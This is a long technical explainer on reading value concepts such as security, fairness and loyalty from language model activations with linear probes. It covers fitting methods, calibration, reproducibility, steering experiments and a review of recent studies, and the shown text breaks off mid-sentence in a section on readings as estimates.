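# Reading value concepts from model activations with linear probes, and how far the readings can be reproduced

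## What a linear probe is and what its reading reports

A linear probe is a small classifier that turns the internal activations of a language model into a score for a concept. The concept can be grammatical (is this sentence well formed?), factual (is this statement true?) or a value such as fairness, security or respect for tradition. Researchers fit the probe on texts with known labels, without changing the language model, and then use it to score new texts. The method takes little extra compute, because the model computes its activations anyway, and it can detect information that does not appear in the model's written answers. The score comes from a short formula, and much of the disagreement about such scores stems from how researchers set up the formula.

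### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of processing stages called layers. Each layer updates a token's vector with information from the text before it. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier.

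An activation, also called a hidden state, is the vector that a model holds for one token at one layer. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probes OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, for moral concepts. The model has 16 layers, and each activation contains 2,048 numbers, so a text of 100 tokens produces 1,600 activations, or more than three million numbers. A probe reduces one activation, or an average over several, to a single score.

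### From an activation to a verdict

The formula is

s = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number called the intercept. The dot means: multiply each number in h by the matching weight and add up the results. Training fixes w and b. The score s is the probe's reading for a given text, layer and token position.

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe had weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and bias b = −0.6. Multiplying the matching entries of h and w gives 1.6, −0.3 and −0.2, which add up to 1.1, and adding the bias gives a score of 0.5. Many probes then use the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), to convert the score to a number between 0 and 1, which here is about 0.62.

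A yes-or-no verdict also needs a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 on the sigmoid scale, the example text gets a yes. The sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so applying this threshold is the same as checking whether the score is above zero. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) uses this rule for its probes, which detect motives. The margin is the distance between the reading and the threshold, which for the example text is 0.5 on the score scale. If a more cautious user raises the threshold to 0.7 on the sigmoid scale, or about 0.85 on the score scale, the same text gets a no, even though the text, the model and the probe's weights are unchanged.

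The probe direction is the vector w scaled to length one. In the example, w has length 0.94 and the probe direction is roughly (0.85, 0.32, −0.42). Activations farther along this direction score higher, and activations that differ only at right angles to it get the same score. In OLMo-2 1B, a probe's score therefore depends on only one direction in a space of 2,048 dimensions.

A concept as rich as fairness may not vary along a single straight line. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that high-level concepts correspond to directions. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, stated it formally and reported finding such directions in LLaMA-2. There is also indirect support. If concepts followed curved boundaries, a more flexible classifier should beat a linear one by a wide margin, and so far it mostly does not.

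Probes are usually graded by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose three fair texts score 1.2, 0.5 and −0.1, and two neutral texts score 0.1 and −0.8. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) probed four models for whether a medical answer is correct. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised AUROC by only 0.037 on average. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), which used up to a million labels, found that the same replacement changed AUROC by −0.001 on average over 13 models. Both results concern truth and correctness, so a linear probe is a sensible but unproven default for values.

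### Where the method comes from

The name and the formula go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer in image-recognition networks, to measure how easily it could separate the image classes at that depth. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to concepts that a user chooses. To test whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, the user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart, and takes the vector perpendicular to the boundary, which the paper calls a concept activation vector. Value probes on language models are built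 the same way, with sentences instead of pictures.

### Three ways to find the weights

Logistic regression looks for the w and b whose sigmoid outputs agree best with the labels. With N examples and labels y of 1 or 0, it minimises

−(1/N) Σ [ y log σ(w·h + b) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w·h + b)) ] + α‖w‖²

which is the form that *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives for its probe. The sum charges each example for disagreeing with its label. In the worked example, an output of 0.62 costs 0.47 if the label is 1 and 0.97 if the label is 0. The last term penalises large weights, with a strength α that the researcher sets. The penalty matters more than it may seem. Reblitz-Richardson's probes on OLMo-2 1B have 2,049 adjustable numbers and 64 training examples each. With that ratio, many different weight vectors can separate the examples perfectly, and the one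 that comes out depends on the penalty or on when training stops.

Ridge regression fits the score directly to the labels by minimising the squared differences (y − s)² plus the same kind of penalty. It suits labels that come in degrees. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to predict, among other things, the share of 50 attempts in which a model answers a question correctly, and chooses the penalty strength that works best on validation data (examples held back from the fitting). No sigmoid is applied, so the output is on the scale of the labels and can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

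The difference of means needs no search. It sets w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples. Mishra and colleagues put the boundary halfway between the two averages, so b = −w·(μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2.

These methods can return different directions from the same data, and *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature, such as topic, along another that is not at right angles to it. Differences in topic then affect any score taken along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel this effect, which separates the training examples better, but w no longer points along the truth direction. The difference of means stays on the truth direction, provided that topic is balanced between the true and false examples. The paper also describes multiplying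 the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which restores the tilt to give the best classification on data like the training data.

In their experiments, the plain difference of means classified about as well as logistic regression, and changing a model's activations along it had more effect on what the model wrote. So two probes can have nearly equal accuracy and still point in different directions. This may not matter to a user who only wants to classify familiar text, but it matters a good deal to someone who treats w as a finding about how the model represents a value.

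### The choices behind a reading

The formula does not show which fitting method, layer, token positions, training examples and threshold were chosen. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tunes the first three.

Alain and Bengio found that image classes became easier to separate with every layer, up to the last. In language models, the best layer can come earlier. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, the best layer for a truth probe lay at 64 to 80 percent of the depth for every size of Qwen2.5. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* used layer 33 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, but it chose the layer by how well the probe transferred between different kinds of truthfulness data, so the best layer seems to depend on what the probe is for. Mishra and colleagues tested every second layer and found that typically eight of them were statistically hard to distinguish from the best one, so two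 competent people following the same procedure could easily choose different layers.

The evidence directly conflicts on which token positions to use. The last token is a natural choice because only its activation can draw on the whole text. The main alternative is to average the activations over all tokens.

- *Grounding Probes* (2026), which looks for unsupported claims in a model's response, found averaging better than any single position in all 28 combinations of layer and model that it tried. The second-last token reached an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.70, and averaging added a tenth or more.
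- EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found averaging better on one collection of datasets and the last token better on another.
- *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* found the last token best with 100 labelled examples, while a learned weighting of the last few positions won with 10,000.
- Taking the highest-scoring token is a further option. It did worse than the last token in every comparison in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which covered truthfulness and sentiment.

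One plausible explanation is that an unsupported claim can appear anywhere in a long response, whereas the truth of a short statement is settled only at its end. The exact choice of final token also matters. Marks and Tegmark read the full stop after each statement. When they read the final word instead, the main pattern in the activations sometimes reflected that word, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. Mishra and colleagues avoided such effects by wrapping each statement in a fixed yes/no question and reading the question's last token, which makes the question's wording part of the measurement method.

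The meaning of a probe's label in practice depends as much on the negative training examples as on the positive ones. Reblitz-Richardson contrasts sentences about care with matched neutral sentences, so a high reading means "more like care than like neutral text". The motive probes in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* mostly contrast texts stating one motive with texts stating the others, so a high reading means "this motive rather than the others". A care probe trained against sentences about other moral values would have a different direction and might ignore whatever all moral sentences have in common. Kim and colleagues pointed out that even a randomly chosen set of pictures produces a vector, because a classifier will find some boundary. To guard against meaningless vectors, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random counterexamples,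 and kept only concepts whose results stayed consistent.

The threshold comes last and gets the least attention. Mishra and colleagues compared the usual threshold of 0.5 with the one that maximises Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Average accuracy rose from 70 to 73 percent. But for one model the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across textbook prose, patients' own words, clinical shorthand and internet slang, so a threshold tuned on one style of writing can be useless on another.

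### Why 0.62 is not a 62 percent chance

A sigmoid output is a calibrated probability only if it matches the observed frequencies. For example, about 62 percent of the texts with an output near 0.62 should be positive examples. The sigmoid does not ensure this, though people often read its output as a probability. Doubling w and b in the worked example raises the score to 1.0 and the sigmoid output to 0.73, and multiplying them by ten instead raises the output to 0.99. Neither change affects the probe direction, the order of the texts, the verdicts at the 0.5 threshold or the AUROC. The apparent confidence therefore depends on the length of w, which the penalty α partly controls.

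Overfitting can also make a probe overconfident. In *Grounding Probes*, a probe on full-length activations ranked its training examples almost perfectly, with an AUROC of up to 0.9995, but reached only 0.79 to 0.85 on new ones. A probe that separates its training data this cleanly tends to give outputs close to 0 or 1, even on new text, where that confidence isn't justified. The outputs also depend on the share of positive examples in the training data. If half of the training texts were positive but only one in a hundred is positive in use, an output of 0.62 that was a correct probability in training corresponds, by Bayes' rule, to a probability of about 1.6 percent in use.

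Mishra and colleagues measured the error by sorting outputs into ten bins and comparing the average output in each bin with the actual share of correct statements. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, was 0.341, where values below 0.05 count as good. Platt scaling, which passes the raw scores through a second sigmoid fitted on separate examples, reduced it to 0.135, but 15 of the 16 combinations of model and writing style stayed above 0.05. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also fits a separate calibration step, and cautions that calibrated outputs estimate how likely a label is given the activation and need not equal any degree of belief that the model has.

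Scores from different probes are not on a common scale, so a reading of 0.5 for security and 0.3 for fairness does not show that a text is more about security. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) standardises the scores by subtracting the probe's average over the training texts from each raw score, then dividing by the probe's standard deviation. The standardised score shows how unusual a reading is for that probe, which at least makes comparison possible.

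### Two catalogues of values

Anyone who builds value probes needs a list of values, and most take one from psychology. Shalom Schwartz's theory has ten basic values, each with a central goal. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz arranges them in a circle, where neighbours share motives and values on opposite sides conflict.

| Value | Central goal | Place in the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
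| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | Conservation |
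| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religious ideas | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and concern for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

In Schwartz's theory, openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence. He characterises people by how they rank these values by importance, since nearly everyone cares about all of them to some extent. A single probe reading contains no such ranking. Liscio and colleagues get closer to one by subtracting a value's standardised score from that of its opposite.

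Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed with colleagues, starts from intuitions about right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson uses a version with six foundations: care (distress at others' pain), fairness (justice and reciprocity), loyalty (to one's group), authority (respect for rank and tradition), sanctity (aversion to what seems degrading or impure) and liberty (resentment of domination). In 2023 the theory's developers proposed a different six, which split fairness into equality and proportionality and kept liberty only as a candidate foundation. The phrase "the six foundations" is therefore ambiguous unless a study lists them.

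The catalogues overlap only partly. Schwartz's list includes security, which has no moral foundation of its own. Fairness is a moral foundation, but Schwartz's list covers it mostly under universalism. Some researchers write their own lists. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) probes for ten values, including patriotism, curiosity and rest.

### Deterministic, repeatable, reproducible, valid

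People who ask whether a probe is reliable may mean any of four properties. It is easy to picture a bathroom scale having or lacking each one.

A measurement is deterministic if the same computation gives the same number every time, to the last bit. The probe formula is simple arithmetic, but *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that the activations that go into it can vary slightly with how the model is run, for instance with the number format or how many texts the computer processes at once.

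A probe is repeatable if it gives the same verdict on the same text when such conditions change, even if its scores are not deterministic. Suppose a lift has a limit of 100 kg per person, and the scale's reading shifts by 0.1 kg when moved from tiles to carpet. A 73 kg person passes every time, and only someone within 0.1 kg of the limit could get different answers. Similarly, a probe reading with a margin of 0.5 keeps its verdict if the score moves by 0.01.

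A probe is reproducible if someone else can gather examples, choose a layer and fit the weight vector w again from the published description, and get nearly the same direction and classifications. A deterministic probe can still fail this test, because rerunning a saved set of weights doesn't test the choices that produced them.

A probe's reading is valid if it measures what its label names. A scale that always shows 5 kg too much is deterministic and repeatable, and if the error is in the plans, every scale built from them will share it. Similarly, a "security" probe might actually track mentions of police and locks. It could return the same score on every machine, and independent teams could reproduce the result by training their own probes on similar examples. It could still give a high score to a text that mocks the wish for safety.

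## Studies that read values from activations

Since 2025, several research groups have trained linear probes, or found similar directions, for values such as curiosity, security and loyalty. All found usable information about values in the activations. What the probes pick up depends heavily on which texts the researchers compared and on who decided which value each text expressed.

### From definitions to stories

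Zhang and colleagues asked whether a probe trained on abstract descriptions of a value also responds to concrete events that involve it. Their ten values are patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. For each value, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones. A language model then explained each of the 800 sentences in up to 80 words, and these explanations became the training texts. According to the paper's main text, GPT-4o wrote the explanations, but according to the appendix each tested model wrote its own, so anyone rebuilding the probes has to guess which model to use.

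GPT-4o next scored every word of every explanation from 0 (no relation to the value) to 6 (extremely related), so the probe had a separate target for each token. The scores look noisy. In the published example for patriotism, "patriotism" gets a 6 and "nation" a 4, but "loyalty" gets a 3, the same as "understand".

The probe computes

P(h) = ReLU(w·h + b)

where ReLU replaces negative results with zero, which suits labels that never fall below zero. Training minimises the average squared difference between P(h) and GPT-4o's score, plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. This L1 penalty pushes many weights towards zero, so the probe tends to rely on fewer of the numbers in h. Here h is the output of a layer's feed-forward block, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. To score a whole text, the researchers averaged the scores of its tokens.

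They did this for six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters: two from Qwen3, two from Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained a probe at every layer and picked the layer where the probe's predictions correlated best with GPT-4o's scores on held-out explanations. The chosen layer was 39 to 69 percent of the way through the network in five models, but 19 percent in Gemma.

To test whether the probes were specific, the researchers applied each of the ten probes to texts about each of the ten values, producing a matrix of 100 average scores. The diagonal holds the matched pairs, such as the curiosity probe on texts about curiosity. If the probes only detected talk about values in general, mismatched pairs would score about as high as matched ones. For example, if a matched pair averages 1.6 and the highest mismatched score is 1.2, the relative gap is a quarter of the matched score.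 These relative gaps were clearly positive for all six models. The comparison is fairer than most comparisons between probes because all ten probes predict scores on the same scale from 0 to 6.

The pattern held for three kinds of text, which do not carry equal weight:

- **Held-back explanations.** These resemble the training texts, and the researchers had already used them to choose the layer, so the result is somewhat flattering.
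- **Concrete events.** GPT-4o wrote some of these passages and others came from Wikipedia, Quora and CNN. An event can involve a value without naming it, as when children find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. The probes had seen only abstract descriptions in training, so this is the study's best evidence that they detect more than the vocabulary of definitions.
- **Reasoning about decisions.** The tested model wrote these texts itself, after a request to analyse a story "only from the perspective of human-value". Such an analysis is likely to name the value outright, which makes the probe's job much easier.

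### Texts that should differ only in the value

A probe that passes the matrix test may still respond to something that usually accompanies the value. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) found an example with security in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*. Their method, ConVA, covers Schwartz's ten basic values, and they first asked GPT-4o for texts that express security and texts that do not. The positive texts often contained words such as "online", "digital" and "financial". Excluding common words such as "the", 22 of the 25 most frequent words in the positive texts were not among the 25 most frequent in the negative texts. A classifier could do well on these examples by detecting talk about computers and money.

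To correct this, GPT-4o wrote the examples in pairs. It first produced positive texts with varied pronouns, sentence structures and situations. Then, given each positive text, it wrote a counterpart in which the characters act on the opposite value while everything else stays as similar as possible. After this change, only 8 of the 25 most frequent positive words were unique to the positive side, including "safe", "secure" and "peace". "Financial" now appeared on both sides. A hundred pairs per value were enough.

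The researchers fitted a logistic regression to each set of pairs at every layer and called the resulting probe direction the value vector. They then listed the tokens that each vector promotes in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The achievement vector gave "perseverance" and "persistence", and the hedonism vector gave "indulge" and "gourmet". The security vector gave "diligence" and "awareness", but also "Installing" and "/security", which suggests that some of the word's computing sense remained after the correction. Those last two tokens could also be noise, since fragments of program code appear in the lists for power and benevolence too.

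Pairing also changed what a high reading means. The negative texts for security now feature words such as "freely" and "unpredictability", so the probe contrasts security with its opposite. Zhang and colleagues had contrasted each value with unrelated text.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, took the pairing further in their probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They extracted 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from old books and had GPT-4o imitate the structure of each passage twice, once with the concept and once without it. One pair for ambition is "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and "I need the followers to see this", each attributed to a speaker. The researchers discarded pairs that named the concept, for example with a word containing "ambit" or "aspir". The four datasets contain between 8,296 and 15,350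 examples each.

The probes worked on all seven models tested, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. In Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe reached 91 percent accuracy at layer 15 and 92 percent at the last layer. The researchers trained five probes per layer with different random seeds, and the accuracies they tabulate for ambition had standard deviations below one percentage point. This is only limited evidence of reproducibility, because a linear probe with 4,096 weights and more than 8,000 training examples has little room to vary between seeds. A harder test would be to have GPT-4o write a new set of examples and check whether the results hold, which changing the seed does not do.

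At layer 0, each token's vector contains no information about the surrounding words, so averaging these vectors over a text amounts to listing its words without their order. A probe on that average still reached 87 percent for ambition. The pairs matched in sentence structure, but word choice alone was enough to tell most of them apart.

To test the probes further, the researchers used GPT-4o again to write 50 stories per concept. Each story has 32 sentences, and only the two sentences that link its three paragraphs express the concept. The output of a probe that reads the most recent token rose above 0.5 on average in those two sentences and fell again afterwards. A probe on the running average of all tokens did not show this pattern, because two sentences hardly change the average of a long text. The activation of a single token evidently contains some information about whether the concept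 is present at that point in the story.

The study's check against random labels cannot show whether the original probe detected ambition or only words associated with it. The researchers trained probes on shuffled labels, tested them on correct ones and found about 50 percent accuracy. Any classifier trained this way would score about the same, because shuffled labels contain nothing to learn.

### Posts written by people

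Most of the texts so far came from language models, but Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, tested their directions on Reddit posts that people had written and other people had labelled. The study covers five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in 14 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A base model has only learned to predict text, and instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests.

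The researchers started from a published set of one-sentence scenarios and had gpt-5-mini, another OpenAI model, expand it to about 200 per foundation. They added a similar number of scenarios in which someone breaks a social convention without doing anything immoral. The care direction is the difference between the mean last-token activations for the care scenarios and the convention scenarios. They computed each activation ten times and used the mean to reduce random variation.

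For each Reddit post, they took the activation of the last token and measured how far it lay along the direction. Posts that people had labelled with a foundation tended to score higher than posts without moral content, for all five foundations in all seven base models, but the differences were small. The typical AUROC for authority, the easiest foundation, was 0.61, which means that the post without moral content scored higher in about 39 of 100 random pairs. For loyalty, the hardest, it was 0.56. The best base model averaged 0.66 over the five foundations. These figures are slightly optimistic because they come from the layer that separated the same posts best.

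Yu and colleagues describe the encoding as "isomorphic to human judgment", but an AUROC near 0.6 is weak evidence for that claim. The result does show that directions built from clean, invented scenarios retain some signal on messier real text, though not enough to judge any single post.

The choice of layer also matters more here than in the other studies. In a third of the layers of the base Llama-3.1-8B model, posts about a foundation scored below posts without moral content, the reverse of the expected order. After instruction tuning, this happened in only 4 percent of the layers. A robustness check with two other measures of separation gave nearly the same ranking of models and foundations, but it used the same scenarios, so it cannot show how stable the directions are.

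### Do the directions form Schwartz's circle?

If probes capture values and not just topics, the directions for related values should be similar, and those for conflicting values should point apart. Schwartz's circle shows which values are related and which conflict. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Steering Geometry*, using a version of Schwartz's list divided more finely into 20 values. They assembled about 26,000 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer meant to be neutral towards it, and sampled 200 examples per value.

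Twenty values spaced evenly around a circle are 18 degrees apart. For two values that are k steps apart, the predicted similarity is

T = cos(18° × k)

which gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. For the measured similarity, the researchers computed one direction per value, subtracted the average of all 20, and took the cosine of the angle between each pair. They then checked whether the 190 pairs come in the same order in theory and in the model, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical order and about 0 for no relation.

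In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the difference of means gave a rank correlation of 0.46. A variant that first decomposes the activations into sparser features gave 0.51, and the average activations for the positive answers, without subtracting the neutral ones, gave 0.22. The correlation rose with model size, from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 at 9 billion. The directions therefore roughly reproduce the circle, but many pairs are out of place. The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹³, overstate the certainty because the calculation assumes that the 190 pairs are independent, when they all come from the same 20 directions.

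This study also has the most informative repeats. With a fresh, non-overlapping sample of 200 examples per value, the correlation for the difference of means went from 0.46 to 0.44 in Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.53 in Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers selected examples with a single value label where possible, it fell to 0.32 in Qwen and 0.43 in Llama. The overall arrangement therefore persists in a new sample, but these correlations do not establish that the security direction points the same way in both samples, which someone rebuilding a single probe needs to know.

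Other studies found relations that do not fit the theories. In Llama-2-7b-chat, Jin and colleagues found that values in the same part of Schwartz's circle had similar vectors, but so did security and self-direction, which should conflict according to Schwartz's theory. This may be because they compared the vectors without first subtracting what all the vectors share. Yu and colleagues found that the directions for loyalty and authority hardly separated the two foundations in any of the 14 models, so a high loyalty reading from one of these models may reflect authority just as much. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the models, although moral foundations theory traditionally groups fairness with care.

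The studies also report different effects of instruction tuning, though their findings are compatible. *Steering Geometry* found that it reduced the correlation for the difference of means from 0.46 to 0.24. Yu and colleagues found that it weakened the moral directions in most Qwen models but strengthened some in the smaller Llama model and in Mistral. The comparison in *Steering Geometry* covers only one Qwen model, so the drop may be specific to how Qwen models are tuned.

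### What happens when researchers change the activations

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers add a multiple of the probe direction to the activations while the model runs, a technique known as steering, and check whether the model's answers change.

Zhang and colleagues steered models during reading of a text and then asked them whether the text was related to a given value. In one story, a baker adds an extra bun to soldiers' orders because his son is serving. Qwen3-8B answered that the story was unrelated to patriotism when it was not steered, but related when it was steered strongly along the patriotism direction. Steering also changed the decision Llama-3-8B made when choosing a restaurant for friends with different dietary needs. Steered towards equality, it chose the restaurant with options for everyone instead of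 the popular one.

The same intervention had no visible effect on abstract descriptions, where the average probability of the answer "relevant" stayed near 50 percent however strong the intervention was. The researchers suggest that abstract values may work as stable anchors inside the model, or that the descriptions lie in regions where the intervention has no effect. A simpler explanation is that the models were already nearly certain about every description, and the 50 percent is the average of clear yeses and clear noes. An intervention that raises a probability from 50 to 73 percent would raise one of 99.9 percent only to 99.96. The researchers had removed the cases on which the model was very certain from the stories and decisions, but not from the descriptions. Until somebody repeats the test with ambiguous descriptions, the asymmetry may reflect the choice of texts more than how models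 store values.

Jin and colleagues calculated the smallest push that would satisfy the probe. If P₀ is the desired sigmoid output, the activation has to move along the probe direction by

ε = (σ⁻¹(P₀) − w·h − b) / ‖w‖

where σ⁻¹ converts the output back into a score. Suppose w has length 0.94, the current score is 0.5 and the target output is 0.9. The score must rise to 2.2, so the activation moves by 1.7/0.94, or about 1.8. Activations that already meet the target stay as they are. Three human raters found that this made Llama-2-7b-chat prioritise the intended value in 79 to 87 percent of its answers, compared with 30 to 43 percent when a prompt told the model to play a person with that value.

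Steering, which moved activations along a value direction at many layers, disturbed much besides the value. Accuracy on four subjects from a standard knowledge test fell from 48 to 27 percent. It recovered to 46 percent when a separate classifier switched steering off for questions unrelated to values.

Yu and colleagues measured the effect with a moral foundations questionnaire. At the layer that responded best, the answers moved almost in proportion to the strength of the push in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. This is good evidence that the directions are connected to what the models write.

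Successful steering does not prove that a direction represents the value. Abootorabi and colleagues tested both directions computed from differences in activations and vectors that an optimiser had adjusted until the model chose the desired answers. One optimiser-based method raised the share of value-aligned answers in Qwen3.5-9B by 9.6 percentage points, close to the 11.7 points for the difference of means. But its vectors had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with Schwartz's circle, which is not distinguishable from chance. Many directions can change an answer, and only some of them are related to how the model organises values. Steering also doesn't show which values a model itself holds, which requires probes of its own preferences.

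### When one model writes, labels and judges

The five studies relied on people to very different degrees, and only two of them report how results varied across seeds or samples.

| Study | Who wrote the training texts | Who supplied the labels | Variation reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o, possibly also the tested models | GPT-4o, word by word | None |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's instructions; people checked 200 texts | None in the main results |
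| Yu and colleagues | Psychologists and gpt-5-mini | The scenario categories, reviewed by experts; people labelled the test posts | None across seeds or new scenarios in the main results |
| Abootorabi and colleagues | Mostly people for positive answers, Gemma 4 for negative ones | Mostly crowdworkers | New sample, paraphrased texts |
| Abdelwahab and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, checked against 360 to 600 human labels per concept | Five seeds per layer |

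GPT-4o wrote training texts in three of the five studies. For Jin and colleagues, it also wrote the test questions and judged the steered answers. Accuracy on held-back examples therefore measures agreement with GPT-4o on texts in its own style. If GPT-4o associated security mainly with computers, it would write examples about passwords, label them as security, and, as the judge, accept answers about passwords as proof that steering worked. All the scores would be high, so a reader could not detect the mistake from them.

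Human spot checks reveal only part of this bias. Three people checked 200 of Jin and colleagues' paired texts and approved 95 to 99 percent of them. A sentence about choosing a strong password is a good example of security, so a person who reads it on its own should approve it. The bias is in the collection as a whole, and the researchers found it by counting words across all the examples.

Spot checks can also leave out the difficult cases, which are the ones people will argue about in practice. Abdelwahab and colleagues had four people label examples of ambition and envy, and their agreement was substantial, with a kappa of 0.75 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Before testing GPT-4o against these labels, they removed examples where the vote was tied or could have changed if unsure annotators had decided differently. These made up 37 of 397 examples for ambition and 29 of 500 for envy. GPT-4o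 then matched the human label in 98 and 93 percent of cases. The researchers had also revised its instructions until accuracy passed 90 percent.

Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the concrete events, and the ratings agreed well with the probe scores. This makes a quirk of GPT-4o a less likely explanation. But the three judges learned from much of the same text and may have picked up the same associations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent people.

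Human-written texts avoid this circularity, but if they are paired with machine-written ones, a classifier could succeed by telling human prose from machine prose. In *Steering Geometry*, most positive answers come from arguments that people wrote and crowdworkers labelled, while the model Gemma 4 wrote the neutral answers and filtered out poor ones. A manual check of 100 generated answers found 89 valid. When the researchers had Gemma 4 paraphrase both sides, the correlation with Schwartz's circle barely changed. Subtracting the average of all 20 directions also removes any style difference they share. A probe for a single value doesn't have this correction, so a security probe trained on the original pairs might still give a text a higher reading because a person wrote it.

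## Three views of what a probe reading is

A security probe that scores human-written text higher than machine-written text will do so every time anyone runs it. It could be seen as a sound instrument with a bias, as a poor estimate, or as not a security probe at all, depending on what one takes a reading to be. Published work contains something close to each view, though most of it concerns response quality, harmful requests or a model's awareness of being tested rather than values.

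### A reading as a measurement

An alternative to using a probe is to ask the model. A language model answers by computing a probability for every possible next token and, in ordinary use, sampling one according to those probabilities. Suppose it has to rate a text's fairness from 1 to 10, and it gives 7 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 6 a probability of 0.2. About half of its answers will be something other than 7, although neither the text nor the model has changed. A probe computes its score from the activations, without sampling. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), which aims for stable ratings of response quality, describes such scores as "deterministic (for fixed inputs)". The scores are also real numbers, so a probe can rank two responses that would both get a 7.

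Determinism alone is not enough to justify using probes. Greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most likely token, also removes the random draw, and Girrbach and colleagues exempt it from their complaint about instability. They also propose averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, which gives 7.1 in the example and needs no probe. Another reason to use probes, which the same paper gives, is that a model's output probabilities may not faithfully reflect its internal state.

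Another reason to use probes is to save compute. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing a large model that writes out its judgements with classifiers on a small model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes proposals for misuse detectors that avoid running a second language model over the text.

Asking a model about its state can also change that state, because the question becomes part of the text that the model processes. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compare models' ratings of their own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity with probe readings of the same states. They take one probe reading over the model's response before the rating question appears, and another at the start of its answer to that question. Only the earlier reading concerns the state that the question is meant to reveal.

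Questionnaires about values raise related worries. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) examines how prompting and decoding methods affect the answers, and *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) examines the wording of the prompts. ("Probing" in that title means giving a model a questionnaire, not fitting a linear probe.) Girrbach and colleagues and Li and colleagues both read activations after a prompt that asks for an evaluation, so their probe scores can also depend on how they ask.

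Zhang and colleagues make the most ambitious argument, that a value probe picks out a component the activation really contains. They assume that an activation is a sum of feature vectors, each nearly at right angles to the others. Each vector's direction represents a meaning, and its length gives the strength. Suppose an activation consists of 3 units of a security feature and 2 units of a money feature, and the cosine between their directions is 0.1. A probe pointing exactly along the security feature returns 3 + 2 × 0.1 = 3.2, close to the true 3. If activations are built like this and training finds the right direction, a reading measures the model's own state in a fairly literal sense.

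### A reading as an estimate

The formula for a reading is fixed, but the numbers that go into it are not. Written out with its conditions, it is

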